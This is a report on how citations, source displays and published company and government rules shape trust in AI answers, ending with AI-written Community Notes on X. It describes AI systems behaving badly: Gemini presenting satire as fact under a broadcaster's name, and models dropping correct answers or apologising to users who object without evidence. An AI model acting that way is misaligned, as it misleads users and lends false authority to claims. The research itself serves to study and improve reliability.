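### Borrowed authority

A citation also lends the source's reputation to the answer. In the EBU and BBC test, Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. Gemini presented material from a satirical Radio France programme, including a lewd joke, as fact. It linked to a video from The Telegraph, a British newspaper, that contained none of this information.

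Gemini attributed another claim to a Wikipedia page without linking to it. That page credited "some media outlets" and cited a paywalled article in Le Monde. Someone trying to trace the claim would have had to stop there without learning who first made it. The Radio France journalist who rated the answer objected that the chatbot was spreading false information in the broadcaster's name.

*New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) reports on a survey in which publishers' names were crucial to making AI answers plausible. The article appeared in Press Gazette, a trade publication for the news industry, which would benefit if the finding were true. AI answers can also damage trust in publishers. In BBC research, 42% of British adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors.

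With an official source, the confusion is over who answers for the sentence. The Housing Office answers for its guide but not for a chatbot's summary of it, and a claimant who sees the Office's name beside the summary may not separate the two. (With GOV.UK Chat, the same government publishes both the answer and the pages it links to.)

A source can also fully support the sentence that cites it and still be unreliable. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) describes such a case. A reader who opened the link would find the claim as the chatbot had reported it, and would need to recognise the outlet to know that the source was no reason to believe the claim.

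### What citations do to trust

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Participants saw zero, one or five citations. Some were shown pages that a web search had found for that answer, while others were shown random pages from other people's questions. Each citation appeared as a number in brackets, and participants had to move the mouse over it to see the web address.

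People trusted answers with citations more, and one citation raised trust as much as five. Random citations raised trust less than relevant ones did, though Ding and colleagues report that even random citations raised it. This difference is puzzling because the bracketed numbers looked the same in both groups, and participants moved the mouse over a citation for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations. Each participant saw only one kind of citation, so the difference may come from who was in each group.

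Participants gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they checked. Checking may have lowered their trust, or they may have checked because they already had doubts. Random citations did not seem to raise ratings when participants checked them. Those answers averaged 7.55, which was not significantly different from the 7.73 average for answers without citations.

Li and Aral ran a much larger experiment in 2024, in which 4,927 American adults rated Google's AI answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and climate change. Adding links raised trust by 0.09 on a seven-point scale. Replacing one of the links with a broken or irrelevant one lowered trust by 0.02, which was not statistically significant.

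They conclude that even invalid references increase trust. The other links in those answers still worked, so their experiment shows only that readers don't notice one bad link among several. That is worrying, but readers might have trusted an answer less if all its links had been broken.

The inflation answer shows why readers can't yet assume that an assistant cites sources only when it has found good support. If they could, it would be reasonable to trust its cited answers more, even without opening the links.

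### Whether people open the links

In *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models*, Kim and colleagues measured whether sources help people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Each of the 308 participants answered eight hard factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Theta gave either an answer alone or an answer with an explanation, three links, or both.

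The first two columns below show how often participants agreed with Theta. The last two are estimates of how often people's final answers would be right if the model were right 50% or 90% of the time and people behaved the same way.

| Added to the verdict | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Final answers right (50% model) | Final answers right (90% model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
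| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 45% | 63% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 48% | 72% |
| Links | 73% | 68% | 53% | 69% |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 77% | 52% | 74% |

Links without explanations lowered people's agreement with wrong AI answers by ten percentage points and raised their agreement with right ones by six. The rise was not statistically significant by itself, but the effect of links on right answers differed significantly from their effect on wrong ones. Explanations raised agreement with both. Links are therefore one of the few additions to AI answers that have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

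Links alone did best in the experiment because Theta was so unreliable. By these figures, a model that is right more than about 57% of the time should give both links and an explanation. The experiment's result for links is also close to the best they can do, because Theta's links were all real and relevant, and mostly accurate.

In the experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source, and only 45 opened at least one for every answer that had them. This is consistent with a survey in which one in four ChatGPT users said they click through to links (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*). In a smaller study, 16 people talked a researcher through what they were doing with ChatGPT. They opened sources 64% of the time, compared with 26% in the experiment. People may check more when someone is watching, so a company that tests its links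 in supervised sessions could overestimate how much customers will use them.

When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right final answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had links but didn't open them. Even after opening an accurate source, people usually ended up with the wrong answer. They may not have found the relevant passage, or may have read it after making up their minds.

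Readers could spot some errors without opening a source. Theta's wrong explanation for one question included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share only about half. Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves like this. People agreed with those three 70% of the time, compared with 83% for the consistent wrong explanations. The contradictions arose by chance in three questions, so something else about those questions may have contributed to the difference. Software could still look for contradictions and point them out, which would help readers who never click on sources.

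### Where to put the sources

If few people open links, a designer might try making the sources easier to see. He and Liu (2026), in *Seeing to Think?*, compared four displays. They asked 372 people to research a policy question with a chatbot, such as whether the United States should provide universal health care, and to write a short essay that cited at least four sources. Every display gave each source's title, website and a short extract, but in a different place:

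| Display | Sources opened | Total time reading them | Times the mouse passed over a source's details |
|---|---|---|---|
| List that opens on request | 4.5 | 69 seconds | 5 |
| Card that appears when the mouse is over a citation | 1.2 | 23 seconds | 6 |
| List at the end of each reply | 2.2 | 41 seconds | 26 |
| Sidebar beside the relevant text | 2.6 | 52 seconds | 33 |

People opened the most sources when the details were hidden, perhaps because they often had to click to find out what a source was. People who could see the details immediately scanned many more sources but opened fewer. If the extract contains the relevant sentence, scanning may be the better use of a reader's time.

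None of the displays significantly changed how much people trusted the chatbot. The sidebar did seem to help with the essays when there were many sources. An AI system graded the essays for critical thinking, and as the chatbot cited more sources, scores rose in the sidebar group but stayed flat or fell in the others. With few sources, the sidebar group did worse. By the paper's estimates, it began to score higher than the group whose list opened on request at roughly 20 citations. The number of citations wasn't randomly assigned, though, and people who asked more questions received more.

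Participants in He and Liu's study had to use sources to finish the task, and their chatbots showed them about 26 citations on average. Even so, they spent about a minute at most reading the cited pages. The claimant, who only wants to know whether she can take a part-time job, would probably spend less time.

### Quotations, labels and notices of conflict

Since most readers won't open the source, the most promising remedies put more of it in the answer. For example, a chatbot could quote the sentence it relies on. If the Housing Office's guide reads "You may work up to 18 hours a week, unless section 4 applies", the quotation would alert the claimant to an exception that the flat reply left out. Software can also check a quotation by searching for the same words in the source, which is much easier than checking a paraphrase. This check would have caught the slight change Gemini made to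 a line it quoted from Radio France.

A quotation can still mislead if an exception to the quoted statement is under a separate heading. He and Liu's experiment can't show how much quotations help, because all four displays included an extract. A fair test would show people the same answers with a link alone and with a link plus the supporting sentence, and count how many wrong answers they accepted.

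Labelling sources by type would address a different weakness. The label "satirical radio programme" beside the Radio France material would have warned readers not to take it literally, and "outlet under EU sanctions" would help someone who had never heard of the publisher. However, somebody has to assign the labels, and to individual pages rather than whole websites, since one broadcaster publishes both news and satire. A label can also give a page authority it doesn't deserve. "Official source" would be accurate for the CDC's revised page on vaccines and autism, but it would make a misleading answer more convincing. None of the experiments above tested such labels by themselves.

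Li and Aral tested something close to a notice that sources conflict. One group saw some statements highlighted in orange, meaning that Google Search had found content "likely different from the statement" or nothing relevant. Some answers also had green highlights on statements for which it had found similar content.

On average, the highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points. Trust was 0.34 points lower when people saw only orange than when they saw both colours. If participants saw each version about equally often, these figures imply that orange alone lowered trust by about a third of a point and both colours together had almost no effect. Li and Aral write that showing high confidence also reduces trust, but the experiment can't establish that because nobody saw green alone.

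Some loss of trust was reasonable, because the researchers had confirmed that the statements they marked in orange had conflicting evidence online. But they didn't measure whether people's beliefs became more accurate. People who saw highlighting spent about five seconds less on each answer than people who saw the same text unmarked. They may have taken the colours as a verdict and stopped reading, as some readers did with the diagrams in Villavicencio and colleagues' study.

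Orange could also mean either that a source was missing, so the reader had reason to search elsewhere, or that sources conflicted and needed comparing. A sentence could make a conflict clear: "The Housing Office's guide gives a limit of 18 hours, but its application form still gives 16." The claimant could then ask the Office which is current.

Such notices would have to be selective, because some web page contradicts almost any established fact and reporting every disagreement would create false balance. The system would have to weigh the sources before deciding whether to mention a conflict, so readers would again be relying on its judgement. Citations can reduce that reliance most where one source clearly settles the matter, as the Office's current rules do for the allowance.

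## Company and government rules for contested questions

No source can settle whether a state ought to pay a housing allowance to people in work, because the answer depends partly on what people value. A company that runs a chatbot still has to decide whether the chatbot should give an opinion, describe several or decline to answer, and that choice will shape replies to millions of people. OpenAI and Anthropic have published rules for such cases, and the American government has set conditions for the models it buys.

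### The two companies' rules

OpenAI announced a new version of its rulebook, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new version is organised around five values, including honesty and human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, and supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the model shouldn't shape its answers to please the user. It should be objective by default but may argue for one side on request.

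OpenAI ranks its rules by how easily a user can override them. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that only an explicit instruction can change. Context can override lower-ranked rules, called guidelines. For example, under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a user who asks for a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing.

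An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec ranked objectivity above expressing uncertainty, which was only a guideline, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. That ordering seems wrong for someone like the housing allowance claimant. An assistant could have dropped a hedge without the user knowing, merely because the user seemed to want short replies, whereas the user would have had to request a partisan answer.

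Anthropic relies more on judgement than on ranked rules. Its *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) mostly describes factors and priorities for the company's model, Claude, to weigh. Anthropic wants Claude's confidence to follow the evidence, even where that conflicts with the position of an official scientific or government body. Claude should generally keep its opinions to itself on questions that divide informed people because of their values or because the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, it should state the answer plainly, even if some people won't like it.

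According to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Claude should avoid offering unsolicited political opinions, use neutral terms, and present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. When asked for the best case for a position, Claude should describe the position in a way its supporters would recognise, which Anthropic calls passing the Ideological Turing Test.

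Both companies want to leave decisions to the user. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a new passage warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". In OpenAI's example, the model can point out that a user may regret sending an angry email, but shouldn't treat its own prediction of regret as the user's decision. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new version's examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model or a reader what to do in hard cases.

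These rules mainly govern the companies' own apps. OpenAI has promised never to use hidden instructions to make ChatGPT less objective, but it only encourages other developers to follow the same principles. Anthropic also lets developers configure Claude to reflect their own values, within its usage policy. A political campaign could therefore build a one-sided chatbot on an even-handed model, and its users might not be able to tell from the wording.

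### Three questions about the housing allowance

Suppose someone asks whether a claimant who works 20 hours a week can keep the allowance. This is a question of fact, and both sets of rules support answering no, because the limit is 18 hours, and mentioning any exception the model is unsure about. The answer should stay the same if the user says that 20 hours is fine or that the limit is a disgrace.

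Suppose a user asks whether people in work deserve help with their rent. By default, Anthropic's and OpenAI's models should both describe the main positions, such as rewarding work, reserving help for the poorest and keeping taxes down. The companies' rules differ more if the user asks which position the model prefers. Since early 2024, Anthropic has trained models on a set of character traits, including not expressing personal opinions on subjects such as abortion and gun control. OpenAI's new rules allow the model to take a side on request. If that means saying which side is right, some users may treat the answer as an expert's verdict. Writing a speech for one side is less worrying, because the user knows they asked for it.

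The hardest case is a question that mixes the two, such as whether the government should raise the limit to 24 hours. Part of it is about what would happen, and research may partly answer that. The rest is about whether the result would be worth the money. Neither company's rules require a particular format, but a good reply would keep the parts separate:

> Six of the eight studies I found suggest that a higher limit would lead more claimants to take jobs, though the effect was usually small. The higher limit would also cost more. Whether that is a good use of public money depends on how you weigh it against other uses.

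"Some experts think a higher limit would help, while others disagree" would be shorter and sound just as fair, but it leaves out that most of the studies agree. "Yes, the evidence supports raising the limit" overstates what the evidence can settle, because no study can show how much the extra jobs are worth.

### Checking models against the rules

A published rule doesn't guarantee that a model follows it. OpenAI says its models fall short of its Model Spec for several reasons. Training can lag behind changes to the rules or accidentally teach something that conflicts with them, and it can't cover every situation. A model can also learn to give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, and behave differently elsewhere. In March 2026 OpenAI released Model Spec Evals, a set of test scenarios that covers as many of the Spec's statements as possible, with a few examples each. The company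 reports broad improvement over time, but notes that older models have a slight disadvantage because they are tested against newer rules.

Outsiders can run similar checks because the rules are public. *SpecEval* (2025) used AI judges to check whether models followed their makers' published rules, and reported compliance gaps of up to 20%. In its main comparison, each company's own model does the judging, which makes the test favourable to the companies.

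### Anthropic's paired prompts

In November 2025, Anthropic published a test of political even-handedness. It gives a model two requests on the same topic from opposing sides, such as one to argue for Democratic health policy and one to argue for Republican health policy. Another model then compares the replies. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score.

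The test has 1,350 pairs, covering 150 topics and nine types of task, including essays, stories, jokes and analysis. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded all the replies for even-handedness. It also recorded how often replies acknowledged the opposing view and how often the tested model refused to help.

| Model | Even-handed | Acknowledged the opposing view |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | Below 31% |
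| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | Below 31% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% |

Refusal rates were low, ranging from almost zero for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4. Anthropic treats the top four even-handedness scores as roughly equal. Eleven days after publishing the results, it corrected Sonnet 4.5's figure for acknowledging opposing views from 28% to 35%.

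The two columns measure different things. Gemini had the highest score for even-handedness but was among the models least likely to mention the other side. A model can score very well on even-handedness by writing two equally one-sided essays. That is reasonable when people ask for an essay, but the score doesn't show what a reader who sees only one of the two replies will learn about the dispute.

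The comparison between companies is also uneven. Anthropic tested its own models with their usual standing instructions, which it had recently updated to include the even-handed behaviour it was measuring. It tested GPT-5 and Gemini without standing instructions, and found that such instructions can make a noticeable difference. GPT-5's lower score may therefore partly reflect the set-up, although Gemini scored highest and also had no instructions.

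Using Claude to grade Claude could bias the results, but there is some reassurance that it didn't. The grader ranked two competitors above both Claude models. When GPT-5 graded a sample, it agreed with Claude about even-handedness in 92% of cases, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other in 85%. Agreement between models is limited evidence, though, because models trained on similar text could overlook the same problems.

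Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 and Claude disagreed most when grading Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of replies in which one said only that the issue was complex and that people had different views. Claude marked such pairs down because the other reply gave a real argument for its side. Claude's stricter reading seems better, since otherwise a model could score well by being vague about positions it disfavours.

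The test mainly covers American politics. It also covers only one reply at a time, so it can't detect a model that starts out balanced and gradually adopts the user's view. Anthropic acknowledges that other measures of bias might give quite different results. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), published ahead of the American midterm elections, says the company aims to give political answers that are comprehensive, accurate and balanced. The paired prompts directly test only balance.

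### OpenAI's bias scores

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), published a month before Anthropic's test, describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics. The five questions on each topic are worded to be neutral, mildly liberal, mildly conservative, or emotionally charged in either direction. The neutral question on immigration is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. The charged conservative one begins, "Our country is being invaded".

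A version of GPT-5 scored each reply from 0 to 1, where 0 means no bias. It looked for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering one side more fully when the user didn't ask for that
- refusing a political question without a good reason.

Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, had worst-case bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. A score of zero may be impossible under these strict instructions, because even OpenAI's own reference answers didn't achieve it. Bias was low for neutral and mildly slanted questions and moderate for charged ones, and charged liberal questions had the largest effect. The most common faults were stating opinions, covering one side more fully and amplifying the user's stance.

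OpenAI's test catches problems that paired prompts can miss. If a model flattered liberals and conservatives equally, its replies might look even-handed when compared, but both would score worse on the test for amplifying the user's stance.

OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies showed signs of political bias. This figure is a poor measure of bias in political conversations, because most people use ChatGPT for other things. If one reply in a thousand concerned politics, up to a tenth of those could be biased without the overall figure exceeding 0.01%. The test also left out web search, where a chatbot can favour one side by choosing which sources to cite.

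A small change to a model's instructions can alter how biased people think it is. In a study described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, the political economist Andrew Hall and two colleagues asked users to judge models' answers. Users overwhelmingly perceived a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. With a slightly different prompt, many of the models gave answers that users found more neutral and trusted more. This is useful to a company that wants wide acceptance, but users can also perceive a slant in an accurate answer, and making that answer seem more neutral might make it less accurate.

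### The American government's conditions

Companies also had a political reason to publish such scores. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic was highlighting its neutrality as the Trump administration intensified a campaign against "woke AI".

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which set two conditions for language models that federal agencies buy. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, forbids developers from deliberately building in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

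In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies how to apply the order. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures, and new contracts for language models have to include the two conditions. Agencies ask suppliers for documents about how a model works and how people may use it, and for a way for users to report answers that break the rules. A supplier that doesn't comply could lose its contract and have to pay for removing the model.

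The condition on uncertainty is sensible as written because it ties doubt to the state of the evidence, so it wouldn't justify hedging a settled fact just because many people dispute it. The neutrality condition is harder to apply fairly. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion programmes as its main example of an ideological dogma, so it takes a position in a political argument even though it is meant to keep models from doing the same. The government that judges whether an answer is neutral is also often a party to the dispute. America.gov's refusals to say who won the 2020 election show that a settled fact can be treated as political. A supplier that wants to keep its contract has an incentive to be cautious about any fact that embarrasses the administration, even if no official complains.

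### Covering the range of reasonable views

The tests above check for signs of bias. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Taylor Sorensen and colleagues describe what a good answer should include. They call a model Overton-pluralistic if its response to a question covers all the reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas a society treats as acceptable at a given time. If there are five reasonable views on the housing allowance and a reply fairly presents two, it covers 40% of them.

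Elinor Poole-Dayan, Sorensen and colleagues measured this with about 1,200 Americans in a later study, *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (2025). They counted a view as covered if the people who held it felt that the answer represented them. The eight models they tested covered about 35% to 41% of the views on average. These figures suggest that replies which look balanced can leave out what many people think. Full coverage may not be a sensible target for every reply, though, because few people would finish an answer that described ten positions.

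*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes a standard called maximum equal approval. The same percentage of people on each side should agree that an answer fairly includes their perspective, and that percentage should be as high as possible. Suppose one answer about the 24-hour limit wins approval from 80% of the limit's supporters and 40% of its opponents, while another wins 60% of both. The second is better by this standard, and an answer that won 70% of both would be better still.

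Stray explains why some simpler standards fail. A model that tried to have no effect on people's beliefs would have to lie to anyone who was about to change their mind. Requiring every statement to be true isn't enough either, since a careful choice of true facts can mislead. His standard has the advantage that people on each side judge the result, so the company doesn't have to decide by itself what is fair. (X's notes, which depend on ratings from users who usually disagree, use a related idea.)

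Equal approval works much worse when the two sides disagree about a fact. Suppose 95% of one party and 30% of the other accept an accurate account of an election. A model could bring the two figures closer by calling the result disputed, but that would make its answer worse. Stray intends his standard for controversial topics, so somebody first has to decide whether a topic is controversial because the evidence is unclear or just because people are angry.

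### False balance and the choice of views

Critics can object that such rules produce false balance. The objection is strongest against Anthropic's paired prompts, where the grader checks for similar depth and strength of evidence in both replies. That is fair when the prompts are about two health policies. But if one prompt asked for research showing that vaccines cause autism and the other for research showing that they don't, an honest model should fail, because the evidence supports only the second claim. The test would reward false balance if its designers included such pairs.

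One of Anthropic's character traits for Claude carries a similar risk, because it encourages Claude to answer so that nobody could identify it as liberal or conservative. Voters in different parties often disagree about facts, such as whether human activity is warming the climate, and an accurate answer will then sound like one party's position. The constitution's rule that Claude should be plain where the evidence is clear is a good correction and should take priority when the two conflict.

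A separate objection is that deciding which views are reasonable is itself an exercise of authority. This is true, and a company can't avoid it by making its chatbot more modest. A reply that lists three views on housing benefits, however carefully hedged, still leaves out a fourth. This may be harder to notice than an open opinion, because a list of views looks like a neutral description of the debate. Refusing to answer also requires someone to decide which questions are too political.

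The defenders' best reply is that people can inspect and dispute the choice if the company publishes it. Anthropic has released its prompts and grading instructions, so a critic can find a topic that Anthropic treats as two-sided and argue that it shouldn't. OpenAI has asked the public where they disagree with the balance in its new Spec. This is better than leaving the choice hidden in a model's training, but the companies still decide what to do with the criticism. A chatbot could help by stating in its reply how it selected the views, such as "These are the positions of the four largest parties. There are others." Readers could then ask about the rest.

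### When the user disagrees

Most of these tests stop after one reply, but users who dislike an answer often object. In their study of authority, described earlier, Alnasser and colleagues show that a model can then go wrong by giving way without a reason or by insisting without evidence.

In one study's example, a model correctly names London as the capital of the United Kingdom. The user replies that this is completely false, and the model apologises and changes its answer to Edinburgh. The user offers no evidence, and neither did the simulated objections in the study. Two AI judges rated about 96% of the models' original answers to factual questions as correct, so a model that dropped such an answer was usually making a mistake. Across all question types, the share of replies that dropped the original claim ranged from 0.8% for GPT-5.2 to about 40% for a small DeepSeek model.

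Models apologised in 22.5% of replies to mild objections and 42.4% of replies to strong ones, although the strong ones contained no better arguments. Most of the apologies came with an unchanged claim, so a user might think the model had corrected itself when it had only repeated its answer with an apology.

Insisting without evidence is harder to spot, because a low rate of giving way looks like reliability. Only 12% of all replies named a source, such as a health agency. Another 56% gave some reasoning, and the remaining third offered just a bare assertion or a vague appeal to authority. When a user called a piece of advice baseless, models kept it 9.4 percentage points more often than they usually kept advice. They were more likely to back down if the user told them that they weren't qualified to advise. A user who asks for grounds deserves an answer to that question, and firmness alone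 doesn't provide one. (The models in the study couldn't search for sources, so deployed chatbots may do better.)

An objection without evidence can still be a reason to check. Suppose a model is right 96% of the time, and users object to 5% of its right answers and half of its wrong ones. After an objection, the chance that the answer was right falls to about 71%. The model should usually keep its claim, but with less confidence, and look for a source if it can. If the claimant says the limit is 20 hours, the chatbot could reply that the Housing Office's current guide gives 18, quote the sentence and ask where she saw the other figure. If she has a newer letter from the Office, the chatbot should change its answer.

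Questions of value need different treatment. A user who says that fairness to taxpayers matters more to her than rewarding work hasn't made an error, so the model has no reason to correct her or apologise. It can accept her priority and help her think through what follows from it, but it should keep describing the opposing view as accurately as it did before she stated her own.

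## AI-written notes on X

OpenAI and Anthropic decide which views their chatbots should present, while the social network X leaves a similar decision to its users. In its Community Notes programme, volunteers write short notes that correct or add context to other people's posts. X displays a note to everyone only if volunteers who usually disagree with one another rate it helpful. AI systems have also written notes since September 2025, and they now write more than half of those that appear.

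### How raters decide which notes appear

Twitter, now X, launched Community Notes in 2021 under the name Birdwatch. According to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026), volunteers need an account at least six months old, a verified phone number and a clean record. They start by rating other people's notes and can earn the right to write their own. X limits a note to 280 characters and requires a link to a source.

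Suppose someone posts that the government gives a housing allowance to anyone who asks. One volunteer proposes the note "Another lie from people who despise the poor. Most claimants have jobs." Another proposes "Claimants must work fewer than 18 hours a week, according to the Housing Office's guide." Raters mark each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the software counts as 1, 0.5 and 0. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the core of the model that the software fits to these ratings:

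predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

As Li and Bakker (2026) explain in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, the software infers raters' viewpoints from who has agreed with whom in the past, and these inferred viewpoints closely match political leanings. Suppose the overall mean is 0.1, and two raters of average leniency (0) have viewpoints of +1 and −1.

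| Note | Helpfulness | Viewpoint | Predicted rating from the rater at +1 | Predicted rating from the rater at −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Another lie..." | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| "Claimants must work..." | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

For the first note, the rater at +1 has a predicted rating of 0.1 + 0 + 0.1 + (1 × 0.8) = 1.0. For the rater at −1, the last term is −0.8, so the predicted rating is −0.6. That is below the bottom of the scale, which makes it a clear prediction of "not helpful".

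X publishes a note if its helpfulness score is above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.4, only the second note passes. If nine in ten raters had a viewpoint of +1, about 90% would call the first note helpful, and it could easily win an ordinary vote. Its helpfulness score would still be 0.1, because the model attributes that approval to the viewpoint those raters share with the note.

The software also keeps a note's helpfulness score close to zero until enough ratings come in. In practice, a note needs about ten ratings to appear, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026).

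### How an AI system earns the right to write

Li and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes at X, proposed in June 2025 that people and AI systems both write notes but only people rate them. They argued that trust in a note depends on who evaluates it rather than who drafts it. X announced AI note writers a few days later, promising that their notes would appear "if found helpful by people from different perspectives", quoted in The Week's *A new era for fact checking on social media* (2025). The AI writers cannot rate anyone else's notes, according to Analytics India Magazine.

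Miller and colleagues, who run the programme, describe the rules. Any developer can register an AI writer, which first writes practice notes that nobody rates. Software then checks the latest 50:

- At least 95% must have working links.
- At least 98% must pass a filter for harassment and abuse.
- A model scores how well each note addresses the post's claims without adding opinion. At least 30% of the notes must score above the bottom fifth of published notes, and no more than 30% may score below the bottom twentieth.

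These checks don't establish that a note is true or that its sources support it. Raters have to judge that.

Once admitted, an AI writer can submit a limited number of notes a day. The limit depends on its hit rate, which is the number of its recent notes rated helpful minus the number rated not helpful, divided by all its recent notes. For example, if raters find 16 of its last 100 notes helpful and four unhelpful, and reach no verdict on the other 80, its hit rate is 12% and it can submit up to 110 notes a day. A rate of 20% allows the maximum of 500. The limit drops to five a day if raters reject three of the last five notes on which they reached a verdict, and to two if they reject eight of the last ten.

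Raters see purple text identifying the note as AI-written. The same text appears on the note's detail page, which ordinary readers would apparently have to open to learn that an AI wrote it.

The most productive AI writer, Community Writer, belongs to SpaceXAI, which runs both X and Grok. Two versions of Grok, one trained on past notes and ratings, research a post and draft up to three notes each. Other models then reject drafts that raters would probably dislike. If the post contains pictures or video, one of these models also compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the cited pages. After submission, the software checks the ratings every minute and deletes notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. In June 2026, Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of published ones, while its notes received 22% of all ratings. It must follow the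 same rules as other AI writers, and its code is public.

### AI notes compared with human notes

The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that, in the first seven months, AI writers' notes were published about twice as often as human notes. Among notes on which raters reached a verdict, 88.8% of the AI notes and 68.5% of the human notes were rated favourably. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) found a similar advantage for AI notes in the spring of 2026. But Li and Bakker, who built their own AI writer and compared its notes with human notes on the same posts, found that the human notes did better.

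| Study | Comparison | AI notes published | Human notes published |
|---|---|---|---|
| R Street Institute | All notes, September 2025 to March 2026 | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| De and colleagues | All notes, February to May 2026 | 14.1% | 9.0% |
| Li and Bakker | Notes on the same posts, November 2025 to January 2026 | 13.1% | 18.0% |

The first two comparisons favour AI writers because people can write about any post, however obscure, while AI writers choose from posts that users have already questioned. The third put the AI writer at a disadvantage because it had to wait for users to question a post. Where a post had both human and AI notes, 66% of the human notes came first, and early notes collect more ratings.

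Li and Bakker compared how individual raters judged AI-written and human-written notes. Among raters who had seen every note on a post, the AI notes had a slightly higher average helpfulness score (0.21 compared with 0.18). People who rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post gave them the same rating 71% of the time, preferred the AI note 15.8% of the time and the human note 13.2%. Li and Bakker estimated the AI notes' advantage at about 0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale among centrist and left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones, although they write that AI notes did better across the political spectrum.

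AI writers are worst at recognising when a post needs no correction, and an unneeded note wastes raters' time even if it is accurate. Among raters who had criticisms, 36.6% said the AI note wasn't needed, compared with 25.7% for human notes. The R Street Institute gives the example of a note that correctly identified where a meme character came from, on a post that was only making a joke.

De and colleagues also studied a hybrid that X introduced in February 2026, in which Grok drafts a note and volunteers suggest changes. The suggestions improved the drafts. Grok adopted about 38% of criticisms of its sources but only 1% of comments that expressed a value judgement. But only 1.8% of these notes were rated helpful. A shortage of raters is one likely reason. The typical hybrid note had five raters, while the typical human note had 23. Most people who rated a first draft also never rated the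 second.

### Speed, coverage and trust

Notes work better if they appear early, because they can't affect people who have already seen and shared the post. Miller and colleagues cite research by Slaughter and colleagues in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. In June 2026, when the Community Writer and another writer both proposed notes on a post, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time. But faster drafting removes only part of the delay. The R Street Institute found that raters took a median of about six hours to reach a verdict, whoever had written the note.

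AI writers have increased coverage. Between September 2025 and September 2026, the number of notes published each day rose by 86%. Of the posts with a published note in June 2026, 42% had no human proposal and 30% had no AI proposal. Miller and colleagues suggest that where there was no human proposal, people saw the AI notes and felt no need to write their own. Perhaps nobody would have written about those posts anyway, or perhaps volunteers had begun to leave the work to AI. That last explanation doesn't fit the earlier data, in which human output stayed between about 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month through early 2026.

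Note writing has become much more concentrated. In late 2025 eight AI accounts wrote 5–10% of the notes visible each day, according to Columbia Journalism Review. By May 2026 eight AI contributors were writing 50.3% of them, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*. Human writing was already uneven, with the top 1% of authors writing almost a third of helpful notes in 2024, according to Indicator's *Community fact-checking on X survived Elon Musk. It may not survive AI*. But that 1% was hundreds of people, and a fault in one of eight AI systems could affect thousands of notes. Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, told Indicator that the growing number of published AI notes shows that people value them.

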